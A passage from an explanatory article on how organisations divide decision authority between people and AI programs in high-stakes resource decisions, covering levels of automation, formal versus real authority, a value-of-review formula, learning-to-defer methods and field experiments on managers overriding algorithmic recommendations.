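# Dividing decision authority between humans and AI in high-stakes resource decisions

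## What is divided when a machine recommends and a person decides

A resource decision settles who gets how much of something in short supply: which warehouse receives the last pumps, how much ore a mill takes in a shift, how much water a utility releases from a reservoir. Companies and utilities have long used computers to keep records and do calculations for these decisions. Increasingly, they also use artificial intelligence (AI) to work out what to do. AI here means software that learns from data or searches through many possible plans. Some of these systems make recommendations, which take effect only if a person accepts them. Others act by themselves while a person watches.

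Dividing authority between people and machines means settling who may propose an action, who may stop or change it, and who answers for it afterwards. An override is a human decision that replaces or changes what the machine proposed or did. Organisations often describe the arrangement in one line, such as "the planner decides", which can leave out how much of the work the planner does. The description fits both a planner who works out an allocation from raw stock figures and one who clicks "accept" on four hundred finished proposals, since in both cases nothing ships without the planner.

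### Two resource decisions

Two invented cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a firm maintains machinery at forty sites and keeps scarce spare parts in a central store. Every Monday a program forecasts which sites will run short and proposes a shipment for each, and a planner accepts or changes the proposals. By the following Monday the firm knows which sites ran out and which received parts they didn't use. It can move a misplaced part by van cheaply. After a year it has fifty-two weeks of results to learn from, along with a record of what the program proposed and what the planner did.

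In the second case, power stations fail on a cold evening, leaving an electricity grid with less supply than demand. The whole grid may collapse unless some districts lose power within minutes. A program ranks the districts by the predicted harm of disconnecting each one, and an operator in the control room chooses which to disconnect. The operator may have faced such a shortage once before, or never. Reconnecting a district later cannot undo the harm to a patient whose home ventilator stopped. Nobody will know for certain what would have happened if a different district had lost power, and the residents have no say in the choice.

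A resource decision is high-stakes to the degree that the resource is scarce, so that giving it to one user takes it from another, and that the possible loss is large, hard to undo, and borne partly by people who have no say. The grid case ranks high on all four criteria. In the spare-parts case, the parts are scarce, but the losses are mostly small and reversible. They become serious through repetition, since a mistake that costs €300 at each of forty sites every week comes to €624,000 a year. The firm can also learn from experience by comparing planner and program over hundreds of shipments, while the grid operator has almost no record for assessing either the program or human judgement.

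### Four stages of one decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such a decision into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This has become the usual division.

| Stage | Spare parts, every Monday | Power shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Stock counts and repair orders come in from the sites | Sensors report supply, demand and the load on each line |
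| Analysing it | A forecast of which machines will fail, and where | An estimate of the shortfall and of the harm in each district |
| Choosing an action | How many parts each site gets | Which districts lose power |
| Carrying it out | Picking, loading and driving | Opening the switches |

A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. At the first stage, a clerk can telephone forty sites, or a program can collect the counts and either flag the doubtful ones or discard them before anyone sees them. At the second, the machine can draw a graph of past failures or reduce everything to a single score per site. The firm might automate the first two stages almost completely, let the program propose at the third, and leave the fourth to warehouse staff. The grid company might leave the third stage wholly to the operator and automate the fourth, so that one click opens forty switches.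 Both arrangements can be described as "a human decides", although the person's job is quite different in each.

The stages also depend on one another, because whoever chooses can work only with what the earlier stages provide. Suppose the grid program estimates harm from the number of hospitals and factories in a district and has no data on people who rely on medical equipment at home. The operator may choose freely among the districts on the screen and still cut off the wrong one, because the error occurred during analysis, where no one was looking for it. A company that wants to know how much its AI system decides therefore has to examine all four stages, including the two that look like preparation.

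Writing about newer AI systems, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) make a similar separation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and describe a software agent's authority as four sets of permissions: which data it may read, what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take. They present this as their own working vocabulary, not as an established scheme. It is still useful in practice. For example, a spare-parts program that may read stock data and calculate forecasts, but may not place orders, cannot ship anything, however certain the forecast.

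Real operators act to get information, or recognise a situation and skip the analysis, rather than going through the four stages in order. In a reply to the automation researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions then fail to match what people observe in practice. It is safer to use the stages to list what a company has automated than to predict how its staff will respond.

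### Lists and ladders

The search for a rule about who should do what goes back to early air traffic control. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for a US research committee on aviation psychology, and a single page of it contained eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce them. People seemed better at:

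- detecting small amounts of light or sound
- perceiving patterns of light or sound
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

Machines seemed better at:

- responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- performing repetitive, routine tasks
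- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, including computation
- doing many different things at once

Read literally, the list says to automate whatever machines do better and give people the rest. Several entries are now out of date. Machines have taken over long-term storage, and they now forecast part failures from past records, which is the kind of inductive reasoning that Fitts and his co-authors reserved for people. They had expected such changes and warned that no one could foresee what machines might later do. Eleven years later, Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

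De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a description. Companies tend to automate routine, predictable tasks and leave irregular ones to staff, and no rival scheme is as simple. That is a fair defence of the list as history, but the list is less helpful to a grid company deciding what to automate next, because it leaves out job satisfaction, cost, time pressure, safety and the organisation around the task.

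A second approach replaced the two columns with a ladder. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Deep water was dangerous and expensive for human divers, and a fully independent robot was beyond the technology of the time, so the practical course was for a person to give orders, let an onboard computer carry them out for short stretches, and step in when needed. Engineers call this supervisory control. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from all human to all machine. In the version now in general use, the computer:

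1. gives no help, and the person does everything
2. offers a full set of options
3. narrows the options to a few
4. suggests one
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves
6. allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts
7. acts, then always informs the person
8. acts, and informs the person only if asked
9. acts, and informs the person only if the program determines that it should
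10. decides and acts without regard to the person

The ladder shows more precisely than Fitts's list where authority passes from the person to the machine. If the planner doesn't respond, nothing happens at level 5, but the parts ship at level 6. However, a single ladder cannot show which of the four stages a company has automated, so Parasuraman and colleagues gave each stage its own level. A single ladder also suggests that every increase in automation reduces the person's control, which isn't always true. A planner who no longer spends Monday morning telephoning sites may have more control over the allocation, because she can now see all forty at once.

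### The job that remains

The most persistent objection to both lists and ladders is that they assume a machine can take over one task and leave everything else, including the person's job, unchanged. Critics call this assumption the substitution myth. De Winter and Dodou quote the safety researchers Dekker and Woods, who rejected the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses" and wanted designers to ask how people and machines can coordinate instead of who does what.

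The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had already described the result in automated process control. A designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves behind the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These may form an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them. They are mostly monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that monitors without skill would not know what to look for and would be useless when they had to take over. *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), from the US National Research Council, noted the growing number of jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do.

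Both invented cases show the effect, at different speeds. When the planner built each allocation by hand, she knew which site managers ask for double what they need. After two years of approving proposals, she may no longer know, and her successor will never learn. The grid operator has a worse problem, because on the rare evening when the program fails, the operator needs a skill that ordinary evenings give no chance to practise.

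De Winter and Dodou point out that Fitts's 1951 report, the target of this criticism, itself urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over after a breakdown. It also warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill in manual flying, and that no one can decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the situation shortly before it began. Later readers kept the report's list but forgot these warnings. The question of who does what remains despite the criticism, since anyone who installs a program has to specify what it will do. But the criticism does mean that the specification is incomplete until it covers the work left to a person and whether a person can actually do it.

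### Formal and real authority

A person can hold the right to decide and have little influence on what happens. Economists call the recognised right to make a decision formal authority, and actual influence over what is decided real authority. Aghion and Tirole (1997) developed the distinction for relations between people in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. For example, shareholders formally control a board that top executives may dominate, and those executives often approve, with little scrutiny, projects that their divisions have prepared. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, real authority depends on who has the information. Overload and urgency are among the things that shift it towards subordinates, because a superior with too many files or too little time relies on whoever has read them.

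The same mechanism operates when the subordinate is a program. The planner has forty sites and ten kinds of part, so she receives four hundred proposals each Monday. If she has two hours to review them, she has eighteen seconds for each. Checking one properly would mean opening the repair history and perhaps telephoning the site, so she checks a handful and accepts the rest. Her job description has not changed and she still has formal authority over all four hundred shipments, but she has real authority only over the handful she checks.

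A high acceptance rate does not prove that this has happened, because a planner might accept 99% of proposals after examining them and agreeing, or without looking at them. The useful test is whether she would have noticed a bad proposal and could have changed it. That depends on her time, her access to information the program lacks, and her resistance to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

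In Aghion and Tirole's theory, giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. The analogy with a forecasting program is limited, because the program has no career and does not try harder when people accept its proposals. When the planner or operator loses real authority, it often passes to the people who chose the program's data and set its goals. In the grid case, someone decided, perhaps years earlier, how to weigh a hospital losing power against ten thousand homes losing heat. That choice may do more to determine which district loses power than anything the operator does on the night. Before we use economic models of delegation to judge when to hand over a decision, we need to establish who makes it now.

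Companies nonetheless continue to require final human approval. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column reprinted from the Financial Times, gives the example of Amazon, which has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. The columnist doubts that such rules work as promised, because AI tools increase the volume and pace of work to review, and argues that an illusion of control can be more dangerous than openly having none. The column supports this with an eight-month study of generative AI use at a US technology company, which found that a surge in productivity came with mental fatigue and weaker decisions, and an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. It presents neither as a test of a sign-off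 rule like Amazon's, but its point about volume and pace agrees with what Aghion and Tirole expect of an overloaded superior.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is commonly said to be in the loop when each machine decision needs their approval before it takes effect, and on the loop when the machine acts while they watch and can intervene. On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, a person is in the loop at level 5, where they must approve the action, and on the loop at level 6, where they can veto it, and level 7, where the machine reports to them after acting. At levels 8 and 9, the person may not be told about the action, so they cannot reliably supervise it.

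Usage of these terms varies. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines being in the loop more loosely, as giving real-time feedback that guides or corrects the system. It assigns human-in-the-loop oversight to medium and high risk, and human-on-the-loop oversight to low risk. It also adds a third role, human in command, for people who keep ultimate authority over the system and its objectives. The European Union's AI Act has its own requirements for human oversight.

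Kandikatla and Radeljić's rule suits the spare-parts firm. If the program ships a cheap filter to the wrong site, the planner can see it in the log and send a van, so watching is enough. The rule does not fit the grid case, which carries the highest risk and allows the least time. An approval step that takes three minutes is useless if the network will collapse in two. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review can cause harmful delay in emergencies, but a scale of risk alone cannot resolve this conflict. Moving the operator onto the loop saves those minutes but weakens the intervention, because by the time the operator objects, the district is already dark and can only be reconnected. The company can still have people settle the order of disconnection in advance, when there is time for argument, and leave the program to apply it.

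The firm can also use different arrangements for different decisions. It could let the program ship cheap filters without approval but require a person to approve any proposal to ship a part when only three are left. It then needs a rule to separate the two kinds of cases, and the program will usually apply that rule.

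## Rules for deciding which cases go to the machine

A rule for dividing cases between humans and the machine has to work before anyone has looked at the cases. The simplest rule compares the benefit of a human check with the resources it uses.

### What a review is worth

Suppose a share e of the spare-parts program's proposals is wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of those errors but also overturns a share f of the proposals that were right. Each wrong shipment costs the firm L, and each review costs c, mostly in the planner's time.

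Without review, the firm expects to lose e·L on every proposal. With review, it still pays for the errors she misses, e(1−d)L, and it also pays for the errors she introduces, (1−e)f·L, and for the review itself. Subtracting one from the other gives the condition under which review pays:

L[e·d − (1−e)·f] > c

The expression in square brackets is the share of proposals that review corrects minus the share it spoils. Suppose e is 2%, d is 60%, f is 0.5% and c is €20. Out of 1,000 proposals, the program gets 20 wrong, and the planner corrects 12 of them but spoils about five of the 980 good ones. Review therefore prevents about seven errors, and her time costs €20,000, so review is worthwhile only when an error costs more than about €2,800. If an error costs €300, each review saves an average of €2.13 and costs €20.

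Now let f be 5%, with everything else unchanged. The planner still corrects 12 errors, but she overturns 49 correct proposals, leaving the firm with 37 more errors than without her review. Review is never worthwhile in this case, and higher stakes increase the harm, because L multiplies a negative number. With these values of e and d, the planner does net harm once she overturns more than about 1.2% of the correct proposals.

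Whether a human review is useful depends on e, d and f. The stakes determine only whether a useful review is worth its cost. This runs against the common instinct that important decisions need a human signature more than minor ones do. Firms often know e but seldom know f, because few check how rejected proposals would have turned out. Researchers have measured both kinds of reviewer error in a few settings, through field studies of overrides and experiments on error detection.

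The example also treats all proposals alike. Suppose the firm can identify a group, such as parts for newly installed machines, in which the program is wrong 20% of the time. In a thousand of these proposals, even the careless planner, with f at 5%, corrects 120 errors and spoils 40 good proposals, and review pays once an error costs more than €250. Her checks reduce errors in any group where the program's error rate is above 7.7%. Because she does harm when she reviews every proposal but helps when she reviews only such groups, much depends on how the firm sorts its cases.

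### What the formula leaves out

The formula assigns the same loss to both kinds of error, but their actual losses may differ greatly. If the program omits a seal, a crusher may stop at a cost of €10,000. If the planner wrongly adds a seal, the firm pays perhaps €150 for a needless delivery. When the two losses are entered separately, the careless planner's review saves an average of €120 per proposal and wastes about €7, so it is well worth its €20 cost. The conclusion that review never pays at f = 5% therefore holds only when her mistakes cost as much as the program's.

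Each review also adds to the firm's knowledge of where the program fails and keeps the planner in practice. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on decisions in manufacturing companies, argues for "intentional inefficiency", in which a company occasionally hands back to people even tasks it could automate fully, so that they keep the skill to step in when something unusual happens. The benefit comes only if a failure occurs, perhaps months or years later, so it isn't counted in this Monday's L or c. The paper gives no data on how often a company would have to do this.

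An average error rate can hide unfairness between sites. A rate of 2% across forty sites can mean 10% at four remote sites and about 1% at the rest. A firm that applies the formula to the overall rate may drop review altogether, and those four sites will then keep running out of parts. Legitimacy is even harder to quantify. Residents who lose power on a cold night may reasonably want a person who can explain the choice and answer for it, even if that person makes slightly more errors than the program. A company can respect such claims by setting conditions that any arrangement must meet, such as a maximum error rate for every site, rather than adding an invented sum to L, which would only hide the judgement.

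The formula also treats d and f as fixed properties of the reviewer, but in practice they depend on how much effort she makes, which depends partly on whether her findings can change anything.

### How authority changes effort

Aghion and Tirole built this dependence into their model of delegation. A superior and a subordinate face at least three possible projects that initially look identical. Each can investigate them, but the personal effort required rises steeply with thoroughness. Each then learns either what the projects are worth or nothing at all. The superior learns their worth with probability p and the subordinate with probability q.

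The superior's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to him. If his favourite goes ahead, she expects only αB, and if hers does, he expects only βb. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the two sides' interests agree. Three further assumptions complete the model:

- Some projects are bad enough that a person who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than pick blindly.
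- The subordinate earns a fixed wage and doesn't respond to bonuses.
- Nobody can describe the projects in a contract beforehand, so the two can agree only on who will choose.

If the superior keeps the right to choose, she picks her favourite whenever she is informed. When she isn't but the subordinate is, she accepts his suggestion. Before deducting the cost of her own effort, she expects

pB + (1−p)q·αB

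If she gives the right away, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed and takes her advice when he isn't. She then expects

q·αB + (1−q)pB

Each person's effort depends on how often what they learn would make a difference. A subordinate without authority gets his way only when the superior has learned nothing, so his return on effort is (1−p)b. If he has authority, the superior can't overrule him, and his return rises to (1−βp)b. He therefore investigates more and the superior investigates less, which creates the trade-off between initiative and control.

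An invented example shows that either keeping authority or delegating can be better for the superior. Let B and b both equal 1, and let the effort needed to learn with probability x reduce the learner's gain by x². If α and β are both 0.5, a superior who keeps authority becomes informed 43% of the time and her subordinate 29%. Delegation swaps the two figures. She does better to keep authority, with an expected gain of 0.33 compared with 0.30 if she delegates. If α is instead 0.8, so that his favourite project suits her nearly as well as her own, she does better to delegate, with an expected gain of 0.42 compared with 0.39 if she keeps authority.

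Aghion and Tirole infer that a superior should delegate decisions that matter little to her and a great deal to the subordinate. She should keep those she already understands well, and those where a division's preferred choice would damage other divisions. The evidence they cite for this is mostly informal. They also describe a middle course, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the superior can reverse his decision afterwards. She does so only when letting the decision stand would do more harm than reversing it. This comes close to putting a person on the loop, and it suits decisions that can be reversed with little harm.

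Another result is that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's may withhold information that would help her investigate, because she overrules him more often when she is better informed. A planner has much the same reason to withhold information if she must log why she overrides a program so that the firm can train it to replace her.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) consider a principal who can give a decision either to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices match the principal's interests more closely than the person's do. The person has to make an effort to learn what the options are worth, and needs a reason to do so. Athey and colleagues show that when the principal wants that effort, she becomes more likely to leave authority with the person, to invest less in the AI's reliability, and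 to adopt an AI that may be biased.

The arithmetic above suggests why if a program takes the superior's place. Suppose the program has the final say and knows the best choice 90% of the time. The planner's own findings then matter only in the remaining 10% of cases, and if effort is as hard for her as before, she becomes informed 5% of the time. If she has the final say and β is 0.5, she becomes informed 27.5% of the time. A more reliable program reduces her effort further under either arrangement, which offsets part of the firm's gain from better software.

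This matters to the spare-parts firm, which relies on the planner to phone sites and find out what the stock records don't show. If she contributes little that the program lacks, the firm should hand over the decision and accept that she will stop investigating. But the firm shouldn't base a precise policy on either model, because people also investigate out of pride, habit or fear of blame, and the models reduce all these motives to a single benefit b.

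### Letting the program pass on its doubtful cases

Under a deferral rule, the program itself sorts the cases, passing some to a person instead of deciding them. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as passing a proposal to the planner whenever the program's confidence in it is below 90%.

A threshold of this kind depends only on the program's confidence. The planner may be no better than the program at the doubtful cases, and she may know something it doesn't about some of the cases where its confidence is high. Computer scientists therefore began to train the predictor and the deferral rule together. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), whose methods learn both from a fixed set of past cases with known answers.

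Joint training matters because the program need not be good at everything. Suppose the planner is excellent with old machines that have untidy repair histories but poor at handling seasonal swings in demand. A program trained alone spreads its capacity over both, but one that learns at the same time which cases to hand over can concentrate on seasonal swings and leave the old machines to the planner. Saketos and colleagues note that later methods keep an existing program as it is and learn only when to pass its cases on. A firm that has bought its software is more likely to be in this situation.

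When several reviewers are available, the rule can also choose among them. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests this on noisy photographs, with three simulated experts whose answers came from real people's labels. After the researchers added noise, the experts were right only 43% to 45% of the time on average. The comparison rule kept any case on which the classifier was at least 50% confident and otherwise picked an expert at random. The learned rule sent images to experts who were substantially more accurate on them. A firm could similarly send pump questions to one planner and conveyor questions to another, if its planners know different things and it has enough past cases to learn who is better at what.

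### When reviewers are scarce

Early deferral methods gave each referral a fixed penalty, as the formula does with c. This is realistic only while the reviewer has time to spare, because once she is busy, every case sent to her delays the ones behind it.

Saketos and colleagues propose a rule that accounts for the queue of questions awaiting expert review. In their model, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) drafts an answer, which comes with a measure of confidence. The system either releases the answer or sends the question to an expert, who may already have others waiting. The best rule is to send the question to an expert when the expected loss from an error exceeds the review fee plus the extra waiting that the referral causes, now and later. The model assumes that experts never make mistakes, so in the terms used above, d is 100%, f is zero, and the condition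 for review simplifies to e·L > c, where c grows with the queue.

The experiments assigned a penalty of 1 to an error, 0.25 to a review and 0.03 to each round of waiting. When an expert is always free, the system should defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. But in the experiments, a new question arrived every round and an expert could clear a case in only 35% of rounds. The threshold is then at most 69%, and it falls as the queue lengthens, so the system should let through less reliable answers when experts are busier.

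A second difficulty is that the system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If the first few reviews at some level of confidence happen to make the program look more accurate than it is, the system stops sending such cases to experts, and no later review can correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues address this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the program's accuracy until reviews have built up, which means sending extra cases to experts at the start.

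The method was tested on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical questions. Each program answered every question twenty times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence score. The score was informative on the mathematics problems but nearly useless on the medical questions. When all twenty answers to a medical question agreed, the larger of the two main programs was still wrong 21% of the time and the smaller one 32%. On those questions, a rule that took the confidence score at face value incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning rule.

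The queues were simulated and the programs were small by current standards, so the two mechanisms should carry over to a warehouse, but the size of their effects won't. A planner who has two hours and needs five minutes per check can review 24 of her 400 proposals. Considered alone, a shipment on which an error would cost €5,000 justifies a €20 review, since at the original error rates the check is worth about €35. But if 24 other checks are worth more, she should skip this one, because the cost of her time is now the value of the best check she has to leave out, not her hourly wage.

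A shortage of human reviewers also leaves some cases to the machine by default. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system cannot defer once the queue is full, so it issues the program's answer, however unreliable. That may be tolerable for cheap filters, but a company with larger losses at stake needs a different default, such as holding the shipment until someone is free. The grid operator cannot do that, because waiting is also a choice about who loses power.

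### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

All of these calculations assume that someone can eventually tell whether a decision was right, which is impossible for many company decisions. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, offers managers a coarser scheme that takes this into account. It sorts decisions into four types by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how bad and how hard to reverse a wrong decision would be). The briefing illustrates the types with One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents at work in early 2026.

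| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts; a human process owner watches for patterns | Grouping customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set limits and handle exceptions; AI acts within the limits | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI define the task together; people judge the results | Drafting campaign ideas |
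| Strategic | High | High | People define the problem and judge the outcome; AI supplies analysis and options | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

In the second row, MIT CISR recommends automating high-risk decisions within firm limits if the right answer is clear. This agrees with the value-of-review formula but not with Kandikatla and Radeljić's rule that higher risk calls for a person in the loop. One New Zealand's leaders, for instance, decided that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and used that rule to determine which customer requests an agent could handle alone. The company also gives each agent a named business owner who answers for its results.

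The strategic example is a resource decision much like those discussed here. An AI agent analyses network data and recommends how to manage power use, but people decide because the choice requires weighing reliability against cost, customer experience and infrastructure plans. Even so, the company has gradually let its network agents act on more of their own results. The boundary between the types evidently moves as confidence grows, but the scheme includes no test for when it should move.

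MIT CISR based the scheme on about thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. It did not compare companies that divide decisions this way with companies that don't, so the scheme is best read as a summary of what managers currently think is sensible. Like a scale based on risk alone, the scheme also does not account for how little time the grid operator has.

Marx and colleagues also consider what the company knows about the task in a form the machine can use, which helps with the moving boundary. They describe a manufacturer that inspects painted car parts. It has thousands of labelled examples, the possible answers are accept and reject, and a mistake does little harm, so the machine can decide alone. When a new part arrives, the labelled examples no longer fit, and a person should check the machine's work until it has learned. For the choice of a factory site, they would use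 the machine to screen locations and challenge the managers' reasoning, but not to decide.

On this view, authority is assigned case by case, so the same inspection station may work under two arrangements in one afternoon. Marx and colleagues want the program to detect when its knowledge doesn't cover a case and request help. This is also a form of deferral, and as with the medical questions, it can fail when the program's repeated answers agree but are wrong.

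### A simulated factory

*HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to compare such rules, because testing them on a real production line would be slow and expensive. It has one version for manufacturing and one for software development. In both, a person and a machine share tasks that are scored for repetitiveness, technical depth, creativity, ambiguity and need for human contact. A learning program then chooses among five arrangements, from human only to machine only, and adjusts its choices according to quality, time, cost and the person's well-being.

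Before the program chooses, a set of fixed rules removes the options that the company doesn't allow. Pelechano and colleagues ran five levels of strictness, each for eight work cycles and with thirty different random starts. "Supervised" means that the machine leads and the person validates the result before it takes effect. Fatigue runs from 0 to 1. These are the results for ordinary production:

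| Rules | Machine alone | Supervised | Fatigue | Cost per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 18% | 0.93 | €147 |
| Light cap on autonomy | 39% | 22% | 0.91 | €145 |
| Stricter cap | 15% | 53% | 0.89 | €151 |
| Cap, plus supervision of inspection, maintenance and process changes | 3% | 83% | 0.84 | €139 |
| As above, plus supervised assembly and human-only safety work | 3% | 81% | 0.89 | €145 |

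The fourth row, which uses supervision, has the lowest cost and the least operator fatigue. The person's share of the work was about a third in both the first and fourth rows, and quality hardly changed. Pelechano and colleagues attribute the gain to a better distribution of work, because supervised work spares the operator the heaviest tasks and a less tired operator costs less.

The finding depends on the setting. The same level of rules worked best in three of the four manufacturing scenarios, but a new product launch went best with no rules. In ordinary software work, the rules only added cost over eight cycles. Over sixteen cycles, the stricter cap beat having no rules in both kinds of work, apparently because the learning program had time to adapt to it. Pelechano and colleagues did not test the fourth row's rules over sixteen cycles.

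Machine-only work scored best in all eight scenarios. In ordinary production it cost €260, compared with €589 for the learning program without rules and €1,265 for a person working alone. The rules therefore help a company choose among arrangements that keep people involved, but they are not a reason to keep people involved.

Either result is only as reliable as the simulation's inputs. The machine costs €8 an hour and the person €32. The simulation calculates work quality, fatigue growth and skill loss from equations with assumed values, and it adds a built-in quality bonus to shared tasks. Pelechano and colleagues chose values for human fatigue, trust and skill that were plausible given earlier research, but did not measure them in a factory. The scoring has no term for a rare and very large loss, such as a wrecked mill. Removing skill loss from the model hardly changed the results over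 eight cycles, so the simulation provides little evidence about one of the main reasons for giving people work that a machine could do.

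## What happens when managers may override a recommendation

Pelechano and colleagues had to assume how well people work alongside a program, but some firms have measured it by acting on staff overrides for some shops, products or orders, blocking them for others, and comparing the results. These field experiments usually measure only the net effect of overrides, whereas the value-of-review formula separates the errors people correct from the good decisions they spoil.

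### Buyers and a stocking program

A US chain that sells replacement car parts tested its buyers' overrides in a twelve-month experiment on more than 30,000 products. Its program forecast demand for each part in each shop from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and flagged slow sellers for removal. The buyers could reject a flag and keep the part, and did so more than half the time. To find out whether they had useful information that the program lacked, the company acted on their overrides in some shops and ignored them in a random selection of others.

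*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. But George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* reports that their overrides raised profitability by more than 23% on growth-stage products, meaning parts that were new to the market. The buyers did worse than the program on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range. If growth-stage parts brought in a tenth of the profit, for example, overrides must have cut profit on everything else by about 9% to produce the overall loss. A company that looked only at the average would ban overrides and lose the gain on new parts.

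Kesavan and Kushwaha explain the split by private information, meaning facts that a person knows but that are missing from the program's data. Car dealers handle warranty repairs and buy the parts directly from manufacturers, so the retailer has little sales history for a new part. The manufacturer, however, can already see how many the dealers are ordering. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers talk to manufacturers all the time, so buyers can ask about these orders. Once a part has sold for several years, the program has its own sales data and the buyer's contacts add little.

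The random choice of shops makes the profit figures credible, but the explanation for them rests on interviews and on the pattern across product ages. The buyers used overrides only to keep parts that the program would have dropped, so the experiment can't show how well they would have set quantities or chosen parts to add.

In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole report a similar pattern in the records of a car-parts retailer. In one product category, managers overrode the program on about 48% of stocking decisions. The researchers judged that about four in five of these overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. But the managers were somewhat more likely to override the program on new parts and on parts with volatile demand, where they anticipated changes in sales better than it did. Since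 the company did not block any overrides at random, these figures depend on the researchers' judgement of what the right decision would have been.

### Old habits and other people's interests

When managers at the fashion chain Zara overrode a program that recommended clearance prices, many of the overrides came from a habit the program was supposed to replace. Zara holds a clearance sale of ten to twelve weeks at the end of each season, and one manager per country sets the markdowns, usually every week. In a 2008 pilot, the program raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. After Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers began to ignore it, sometimes more than half the time. They often cut prices it recommended keeping, or cut them further than it recommended, according to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*.

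Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, used data from seven clearance sales to study why managers overrode recommended prices. Before the pricing program was introduced, managers tracked how many weeks the stock would take to sell out, and their weekly reports still showed inventory. The program recommended prices to maximise revenue over the whole sale, which can mean keeping a price high while there is still a lot of stock. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and four weeks left. At €40 it sells 80 and takes €3,200, while at €25 it sells all 100 and takes €2,500. A manager who wants to clear the stock will choose €25 and take €700 less.

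The data fit this account. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week needed to clear the stock was associated with a 2.3% higher probability of an override and a 10.8% larger change to the price. Managers there also overrode more when they had more prices to set, with each additional price associated with a 6.8% higher probability of an override and a 22.6% larger change. Aghion and Tirole's theory suggests that busy managers should rely on the program more. Franchise managers did so, though the effect was weak. Zara's own managers seem to have fallen back on their old method, which also reduced the number of separate prices they had to consider.

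Zara did not randomly choose which managers could override recommendations, so the study's findings are associations. IESE Insight reports that managers who deviated more often earned less revenue, but they may also have had stock that was harder to sell. The study is better evidence of why managers override than of how much revenue overriding costs.

A manager may also override to suit someone else. The retailer that Choi and colleagues studied supplied both its own shops and independent ones. Its managers reported that the independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the program as a sales ploy. When managers overrode the program for a company shop, they reduced what the shop would stock only 7% of the time. For independent shops they did so 37% of the time, and those shops often went without parts that would probably have sold. Managers overrode equally often for both groups,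 so a company that monitored only the number of overrides would have missed the problem.

Managers can also get the timing of orders wrong. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on stock orders, store managers constantly postponed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended no order.

### Inconsistent judgement

Someone with the right goal and a sensible method can still apply the method inconsistently from day to day. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer tested how much this inconsistency cost a US metals retailer. The company had no price list. Its 17 salespeople priced each request based on the metal, the order size and what they knew of the customer.

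The researchers built a statistical model of each salesperson's pricing. From her past quotes, they estimated how much factors such as cost, order weight and the customer's history affected her profit margin, then used those estimates to predict the margin she would normally charge. The model did not calculate the most profitable price, and it had no information about what a customer had said on the phone. Its main advantage over the salesperson was that it always applied her rules in the same way.

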